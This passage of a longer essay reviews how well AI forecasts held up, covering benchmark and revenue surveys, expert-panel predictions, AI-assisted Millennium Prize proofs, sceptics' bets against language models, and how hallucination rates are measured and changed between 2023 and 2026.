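| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022 did. They slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because developers compete hard for high scores on it. They underestimated scores on Cybench, where many assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish results that made their models look dangerous.

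The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median was around 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Some of the later overestimate may come from the survey's starting figure, which was OpenAI's own. When Epoch AI tested o3, its highest score was closer to 19%.

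Fewer than half of the forecasters also gave 80% intervals, which allow a rough check of calibration. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the intervals contained the result, so these forecasters judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. For revenue, only 58% did. Each row of the table is a single event that hundreds of people tried to predict, so the intervals are weaker evidence of calibration than their number suggests.

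The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which grew almost fivefold from about $6.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons forecast accounted for most of the error. Many respondents doubted that a model could invent a new threat, but the rating could also rise if a model gave useful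 help to someone with basic training, which is apparently what happened.

### Why the 2025 benchmark forecasts were better

The 2025 forecasters looked only a year ahead, while the tournament's participants looked two or three. The shorter horizon probably helped, but it can't be enough by itself, because Hypermind's contestants looked less than a year ahead in 2021 and were off by almost 38 percentage points on MATH.

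The survey's respondents also differed from the superforecasters in background. They followed AI closely and mostly expected it to advance quickly, whereas many superforecasters had built their records on geopolitics. Expecting fast progress does not seem to explain why the respondents did well. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance.

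The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence for their median date of 2030 for human-level machines than it might appear, because those who gave later dates were just as accurate. The AI Futures Project remarks that only a naive reading of the results would put the world on track for 2030. Two people can agree that a model will score 80% on a software test and disagree completely about how much of a programmer's job the model could then do.

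The best explanation for the improvement seems to be that forecasters knew the recent trend. By 2025 they had several years of evidence about how fast scores on a new benchmark tend to rise, and o3 had just shown what models that reason at length could do. The FrontierMath forecasts are close to an experiment, because people answered the same question before and after o3. The earlier forecasters made the same kind of mistake as the MATH forecasters of 2021, though a much smaller one. The comparison isn't clean, since the two groups were different people and the later group had a shorter period to forecast. Steinhardt's improvement between 2021 and 2022, after Minerva, fits the same explanation.

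Many respondents forecast revenue by extending the existing trend, but growth sped up. This method fails when the trend changes, and nobody has shown that these forecasters could predict when that would happen.

### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a monthly survey that further tests these explanations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and members of the public.

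Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 forecast of 33% soon after the survey closed.

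The benchmark's small size exaggerates the jump. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, which is a leap from one but only decent progress from three. Still, the experts were forecasting only a short way ahead to 2026 and had recent results to consult, and they were wrong by more than half. Either there was too little data to show a clear trend, as with MATH in 2021, or the panel's members were less inclined to extend the trend than the AI Digest's readers would have been. The panel and the readers forecast different benchmarks, so we can't tell which.

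In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast task length. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person needs for various software tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

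On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a task length of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result already met the public's forecast for the year and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months remaining, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The experts' figure implies that task length would double about every seven months, but METR's next record was twice the old one. Records rise in steps because they change only when METR tests a new model, so a forecast based on a smooth curve can look wrong for months and then catch up. However, the experts' forecast could not yet have been shown to be too high, and given the stronger models released since May, it was almost certainly too low.

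The panel also forecast when a model would succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had been more sceptical about AI than the experts, but on this question they expected faster progress.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%. For 2030 the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

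AI contributed to solutions of two of the problems in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which presents an unreleased model's proof that a fluid that starts out smooth can develop a singularity within a finite time. At a singularity, the equations describing the fluid's flow no longer give a finite answer. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Up to 10,000 copies of the model had worked for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

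Even the people running the model did not expect this result. They had set it to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize Problems a week earlier, and the researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a much closer forecast. At the beginning of 2025, he said that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which pointed to the middle of 2026. His date was only a couple of months off, but a competitor solved one first.

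Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis sets a tight limit on the estimate's error. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reckons that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language.

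Yates (2026) explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a computer can check that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore a clear case of AI helping a mathematician solve a problem, whereas OpenAI's model produced its proof without one steering the argument.

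If the panel's forecast is read as one about capability, it came true in 2026, long before most of the panel expected. Whether it will officially count is much less certain because of the question's conditions. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that the Clay Institute has to recognise the solution. It does so only if a suitable journal or other outlet has published the proof, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept it. For an AI-assisted proof, five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution probably required it.

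Recognition by the end of 2027 is therefore impossible under the two-year rule. For recognition by the end of 2030, a qualifying outlet would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute, which took seven years over the Poincaré conjecture, would have to act promptly. The experts' forecast of 20.4% will earn a Brier score of 0.63 if recognition comes in time and 0.04 if it doesn't. The 0.04 would be an excellent score, but it would reflect the pace of a committee and wouldn't measure whether the experts had understood what AI could do.

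Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps run the panel, noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, partly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. He suspected that many other forecasters had not seen the statement or had lowered their forecasts because of the rules. If he is right about the rules, the median of 20.4% may understate what the panel thinks AI could do by then.

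A similar Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast is December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The Navier–Stokes proof could qualify once a journal publishes it, but people may dispute whether the AI worked independently. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly with OpenAI's software. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped improve its models. In November the pair announced a stronger solution of their own.

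The AI researchers of 2016 were much further off. Their median date for a machine that could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, was about 2050. A system that can settle the Navier–Stokes problem would presumably do well in it. Their date for a machine that routinely proves theorems good enough for top journals was about 2059. The proving, which looks like the harder half of that forecast, arrived about 33 years early. The forecast isn't fully met, because it also required the machine to choose the theorems, and in September people chose the problems.

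The same researchers had expected machines to handle telephone banking about 35 years before producing publishable mathematics. Developers can train a model on mathematics by having it try millions of problems while a computer checks the answers. No program can check as reliably whether a caller with a lost card was satisfied. It is still unclear whether any bank's software meets the standard that the survey set for 2024.

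## Predictions that language models would fall short

Most people in those surveys and contests expected language models to improve more slowly than they did. Several well-known sceptics went further and predicted that the models would fail at particular tasks, sometimes with money at stake. The same scoring rules apply to these forecasts, but a forecast that no model will do something by 2029 can turn out wrong on any day before then, while nobody can confirm it until the deadline passes. If the forecast is that no model will ever do it, nobody can ever confirm it.

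### Caplan's bet with Barnett

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. The result reinforced his suspicion that enthusiasts showed only the best output. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, challenged him to bet on it. Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

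Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!* By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five. Each side stakes $500, and Barnett has already paid his. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may replace a flawed or unfairly graded exam with an older one.

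Caplan argued from base rates. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of their promise, and he saw no strong reason to treat AI as an exception. One reader objected that a person who always reasons this way will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

Three months after the D, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73, an A and what would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He had published his model answers online and wondered whether GPT-4 had trained on them, so he gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before. It got the top score, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

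He had expected a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI earns an A on each exam with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of at least five As in six is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

If p is 50%, this is about 11%, so the bet was excellent on Caplan's original expectations. After GPT-4 got its first A, he put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which fits an AI that gets an A on about nine exams in ten. He refused to concede, and in February 2025 a prediction market gave him a 7% chance, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The verdict is formally "still open", though Caplan will almost certainly lose.

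Barnett had made much the same mistake himself. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected very fast progress. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, years before the deadline. Barnett later said he hadn't noticed that merely extending past trends implied he would lose.

### LeCun's object on a table

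Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made a more sweeping forecast in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He described putting an object on a table and pushing the table, which everyone knows will move the object too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as "GPT 5000".

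GPT-4 and later models answer the question and related ones correctly. *Testing GPT-4 spatial reasoning and comprehension* found that GPT-3 made mistakes about who was standing to the left or right of whom in a room, while GPT-4 made none.

LeCun's argument is flawed because a fact that no text states can still follow from what people have written. Novels, for example, often describe plates sliding when somebody jolts a table and passengers moving with their train. But a correct answer to his exact question is weak evidence that a model inferred the answer, because the interview transcript put his example into writing. GPT-4 had also trained on images, so its success doesn't prove that text is enough. His forecast about the table still counts as "not met" because he ruled out success for any text-trained model and didn't suggest that a few pictures would change the result.

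LeCun has also used arithmetic to argue that text alone will never produce human-level AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he put a large model's training text at about 2×10¹³ bytes and the visual information that reaches a child by the age of four at about 10¹⁵, fifty times as much. By 2026, according to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he was using about 10¹⁴ bytes for the child, roughly as much as a modern model's training text. The gap had closed but his conclusion had not changed, so the argument now depends on the kind of information vision provides rather than the amount. Fridman had suggested in 2024 that language contains more knowledge per byte. LeCun agreed, but replied that compressed data has less repetition for a model to learn from.

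LeCun responds to individual successes by saying that developers can train a model for any particular task. When Fridman asked whether a model could plan a trip from New York to Paris, he said it "can do this if you train it for it". In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he adds that developers tune models for common questions, but there is no end of uncommon ones, and on those a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly look "totally stupid". He made these points about language models in general, not about the table. They are reasonable, but they differ from his 2022 claim that no amount of text would teach a model this kind of fact. He now says that a model that has learned one such fact may still lack the next.

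The general forecast has no useful deadline. In an essay with the philosopher Jacob Browning, LeCun wrote that systems trained on language alone would not approach human intelligence even if trained "until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*). Leading models now also train on images and audio, so perhaps nobody will ever test this forecast.

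### Marcus's lists of failures

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made more checkable forecasts of failure than most sceptics. He began by listing models' mistakes. In January 2020 he asked GPT-2 how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, and its answer was five. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Its solution for a host whose dining table was wider than the doorway was to remove the door.

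Scott Alexander reviewed these lists in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (June 2022) and found that later versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, called his record "remarkably good", because newer models had corrected some of the examples without solving the general problems of physical, social and practical reasoning behind them. Both can be right, and Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. They disagreed about whether it would keep rising until mistakes became rare, and neither proposed an error rate that would settle the question.

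According to the wiki entry *GPT-4*, Marcus offered a bet that within a day of getting full access to GPT-4, he and his co-author Ernest Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He was almost certainly right, but the bet was very hard to lose. Even a model that fails only one question in a hundred has a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 500 questions.

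Marcus has also made dated forecasts, which are easier to prove wrong. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against Elon Musk's expectation of artificial general intelligence by 2029. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus bet against that too, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

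| Marcus's forecast | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers will find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day | 2023 | Met on time, but easy |
| No massive advance in 2024: no GPT-5, or a disappointing one | 2024 | Right about GPT-5, doubtful about the advance |
| No AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Met on time |
| AI will manage fewer than eight of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 | Still open |
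| No artificial general intelligence | 2029 | Still open |
| Specialised models will still beat general chatbots in many fields | 2029 | Still open |

Marcus's forecast for 2024 was right that GPT-5 wouldn't arrive that year, since OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. But in December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which improved so much on the FrontierMath problems that it is hard to say the year passed without a massive advance. The person who runs the prediction market *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* finds Marcus's own grading of his 2024 forecasts "somewhat debatable", so they plan to judge his 2029 forecasts by general consensus.

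### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The best of these forecasts is a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The winner decides where both donations go, $2,000 from Marcus and $20,000 from Brundage. At those stakes, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

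A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The positions below are therefore only estimates.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, with its jokes and twists, and summarise it without inventing anything | Open |
| Reliably answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
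| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious false statements | Open, depends on the error rate |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Open |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing a case | Open, depends on the error rate |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Open, depends on the error rate |
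| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, almost unaided | Open, partly a matter of taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays almost unaided | Open, partly a matter of taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | Arguable |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably met |

In 2024, the last two tasks looked like some of the safest for Marcus, but mathematical results from this autumn have surpassed at least one of them. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof together with a version that a computer can check. The last task, though, requires a system to convert all 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics, into a checkable form.

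The same proof is the best candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery. The judges would have to accept a mathematical proof as a scientific discovery and overlook that people chose the problem. They would also have to consider the millions of dollars OpenAI spent on the run, though such a run may cost much less by the end of 2027. Their decision could settle the bet, because Brundage can miss only two tasks. If the judges find the books and screenplays short of prize standard, he needs all the others.

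### Taking one model's failure for a limit of the method

Caplan saw one chatbot get a D and concluded that chatbots would do badly for six years. In Alexander's summary, Marcus makes the more sophisticated argument that because a language model makes ridiculous mistakes no person would make, it has no working model of the world and will remain deficient until somebody adds one. Alexander replies in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* that people's models of the world may be a messy collection of partial skills. If so, a language model could acquire those skills gradually, and a silly mistake would mean only that it hadn't yet acquired the ones it needed.

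Marcus drew a similar conclusion from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Language models could not solve it reliably in 2025, even when researchers gave them the method. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus judged the whole technology by this failure.

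A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will solve a three-disc puzzle, which takes seven moves, more than 99% of the time, but a ten-disc puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only about 36% of the time. A tiny error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. If the model's difficulty was in carrying out a thousand steps without a mistake, that would also explain why the method didn't help. The failure is a good reason not to trust such a model with long, exacting work, but it was poor evidence about what later models could do.

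The reaction to GPT-5 repeated the error with a whole product. After the model's release, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent general intelligence "effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* quotes the reply that OpenAI had used the name for a cheap, fast model while holding back a stronger one that had reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad.

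### Moving the criterion

In *My Bet*, Alexander describes the second error as a cycle in which critics list tasks that supposedly require true intelligence, a bigger model does them, and the critics say the same about slightly harder tasks. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds an extreme case in an essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Aaronson complains that people who condemn ChatGPT for wrong answers would condemn it equally for right ones. If no answer would count in the model's favour, the criticism isn't a forecast.

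Once thousands of people have discussed the trophy question, a correct answer means little, and a sceptic may fairly ask for a new question of the same kind and difficulty. Caplan did this when he switched to an exam that had never been online. A sceptic who instead asks for something harder and presents it as the original test is changing the criterion. Marcus says he has always meant the general problem and used the individual failures only as examples of it, which is consistent with what he wrote in 2022. But a reader can't tell how many of those failures would have to disappear before he agreed that the problem was solved. His bet with Brundage sets a much clearer standard, because he proposed the tasks himself and can't replace them now.

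### High scores and unreliable answers

The sceptics have a stronger case for predicting that models will be unreliable than for predicting that they will be incapable. Within weeks of getting an A on Caplan's exam, GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90 when the economist Steven Landsburg tested it on questions from his final exams at the University of Rochester, as *GPT-4 Fails Economics* reports. The questions may explain part of the difference. On Caplan's exam, GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what other economists had argued in print, but only 3 out of 10 for explaining how licensing would affect mechanics' wages, because it didn't apply basic supply and demand.

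An exam covers only a small part of a subject, but we trust it for people because a student who can answer its questions can usually answer others on the same subject. *Retrospective Book Review* sets out the sceptics' objection that this may not hold for a model trained specifically for exams. Some evidence supports the objection. *LLM world models are mental* (2025) cites research in which models' performance fell more sharply than people's when small changes took tasks outside the usual training material. It also cites Go programs that play better than any human but lose to simple tactics that wouldn't beat an amateur. In 2024, according to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about AI-written text.

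Most of this evidence concerns models that are now two or more generations old, and today's models would presumably do better on all of it. But models are still unreliable at some tasks they are able to do. In May 2026, METR reported a record task length of about three hours, but the model still failed one in five tasks of that length. Six of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet require answers that are reliable or free of certain errors, so Marcus could win even though models can already do most of the tasks some of the time.

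Forecasts of failure could also be most useful when they are about reliability, provided they include a number. For example, a sceptic could predict that at the end of 2028 the best available chatbot will get more than 2% of new everyday questions wrong, using only questions that at least 98% of adults answer correctly. Somebody would have to write the questions after the model's release and keep them off the internet. The test would measure how often a model fails on the uncommon questions that LeCun says are endless, and people wouldn't have to agree on whether the model understands how tables behave to decide if it passed.

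## The promise that chatbots would stop making things up

Several people who built or sold chatbots gave dates by which hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) would end. Sceptics, meanwhile, predicted that language models would stay unreliable.

### What the optimists promised

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the chatbot company Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz's article for the journalism website Nieman Lab, describes the exchange that followed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied "Bet?", and Gary Marcus said he had already offered to bet $25,000. Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model still gets things wrong 20% of the time. This definition comes only from Marcus, who wanted to bet against the forecast, and it doesn't specify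 which questions the 20% applies to. The deadline is also unclear, since "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year.

Raza Habib set a shorter deadline in April 2024. Asked on a conference panel how long solving hallucinations would take, he answered "Within a year", according to Royle's (2024) Fortune article, *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*. Habib had been a research intern at Google before he co-founded Humanloop, a startup that worked on training language models. He didn't specify what would count as success, and he thought models could be useful without a solution. "Solvable" in the headline is a weaker claim than "solved", because a laboratory could find a method that no chatbot on the market uses.

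Habib was optimistic because, he said, models are well calibrated early in training but lose that calibration when developers train them on people's preferences. In his view, developers therefore only need to find out how to preserve it.

Two other forecasts were looser. The Jakarta Post's *Generative AI too flawed to be transformative* (2025) quotes Marcus recalling that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, offered in 2023 to bet any amount that hallucinations would go away in three months. Crovitz predicted that models would "begin to stop" making things up in 2024. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its data on false news stories to Microsoft for use in a chatbot, so he was recommending a remedy that his company sold.

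### Why a model invents a birthday

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most influential explanation of hallucinations. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

A model's initial training adjusts it until its output resembles the text it learns from. This works well for anything with a pattern, such as spelling. Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday that was missing from its training text from the ones that were there. It has still learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it supplies one.

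Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical limit by comparing two tasks. One is to produce true statements, and the other is to sort a half-and-half mixture of true and false statements. Producing them is at least as hard, and for a typical model after its initial training

share of statements produced that are false ≳ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

If nothing in the training text separates true birthdays from false ones, a model will misclassify about half of them. According to the formula, its error rate when producing birthdays would then be close to 100%.

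To estimate how many facts are this obscure, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised for judging how much a sample has missed. If many items in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that don't appear at all. So after a model's initial training, its error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, perhaps in an obituary, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

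The theory fits the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in the text. It fits less well with the fact that models have often invented references, since books and articles also tend to appear in many places. The paper's revised version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

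### How scoring rewards a guess

Developers train models further after this stage, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many errors remain because of how benchmarks award points. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing always pays under this rule, however unlikely the guess. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

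p − (1 − p)L

A guess with probability p of being right gains points on average only when p is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore loses points on average once the penalty exceeds a quarter of a point, and it loses 0.6 points on average when the penalty is one point. With a one-point penalty, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty.

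The *Nature* paper tests whether this discourages developers from fixing the problem. The researchers gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA, a benchmark from 2024. They then added a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong. The wrong shares are calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

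| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing in an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the researchers told the models how each answer would be scored, the check improved the results of all four.

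This shows that the usual scoring discourages one remedy, but not that scoring is the main reason developers haven't fixed the problem. There are commercial reasons too. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) quotes Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, as saying that "Accuracy costs money" while being helpful wins users. Answering every question twice, for example, adds to the cost.

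### Error rates from 2023 to 2026

No single test covers the whole period. SimpleQA did not exist when Suleyman made his forecast, and the most useful series of results began only in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark. It consists of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower the score. The table shows the best net score on the benchmark's first version at four points in time.

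| When | Model | Best net score |
|---|---|---|
| At launch, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| Spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
| Before October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |

In late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero on the benchmark described in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the other 36 models gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. In spring 2026, the most accurate model, GPT-5.5, got 57% right and had a net score of 20, so it got about 37% wrong. Later that year, Artificial Analysis recorded 67% right and a net score of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, so it got about 24% wrong.

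In October 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first on this harder version, with 79% right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it got about 12% wrong.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives a much lower figure, describing Carbon, a Google model unreleased at the time, as hallucinating on 4.2% of factual questions. But the benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered in part. Voss also reports that Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right, so the 4.2% applies to at most 55% of them. Carbon therefore gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all the questions.

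On the same measure, Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of more than half. Of every hundred questions, it didn't get 21 right, and it answered about 12 of those wrongly. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. On the benchmark's first version, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate for a time, at 1%.

Definitions differ even more between tests, as these results show:

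| Test | When | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's test of ChatGPT and Google's Bard | 2023 | Known false news claims that the chatbot repeated | 80–98% |
| SimpleQA, four leading models | Late 2025 | Wrong answers to obscure questions | 28–47% |
| Vectara's summarising test, three models | July 2026 | Summaries with claims that the document doesn't support | 3.3–7% |
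| A study of financial questions | September 2026 | Questions not answered correctly | 57% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | Wrong answers to difficult questions | About 12% |

These results do not show whether hallucinations became more or less common, because the tests measured different things. Comparing the first row with the last would suggest a fall of more than 80%, while comparing the summarising test with the financial study would suggest at least an eightfold rise over the summer. Randall (2026) reported the financial study two months after the summarising test, in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. NewsGuard chose claims that were already fooling people, whereas Vectara gave each model a document and asked only for a summary. The financial study counts every failure to answer correctly, which may include answers that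 were incomplete rather than invented.

The most reliable evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, where the questions stayed the same for most of a year and the best score rose from about 5 to 44. The *Nature* version of the Kalai paper concludes that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models.

### What web search adds

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience test what a model can recall. Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer, which should help most with facts that are rare in the training text but easy to look up. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but they explain that a model that has learned to guess will still guess if the search finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't help with mistakes of reasoning, such as when DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

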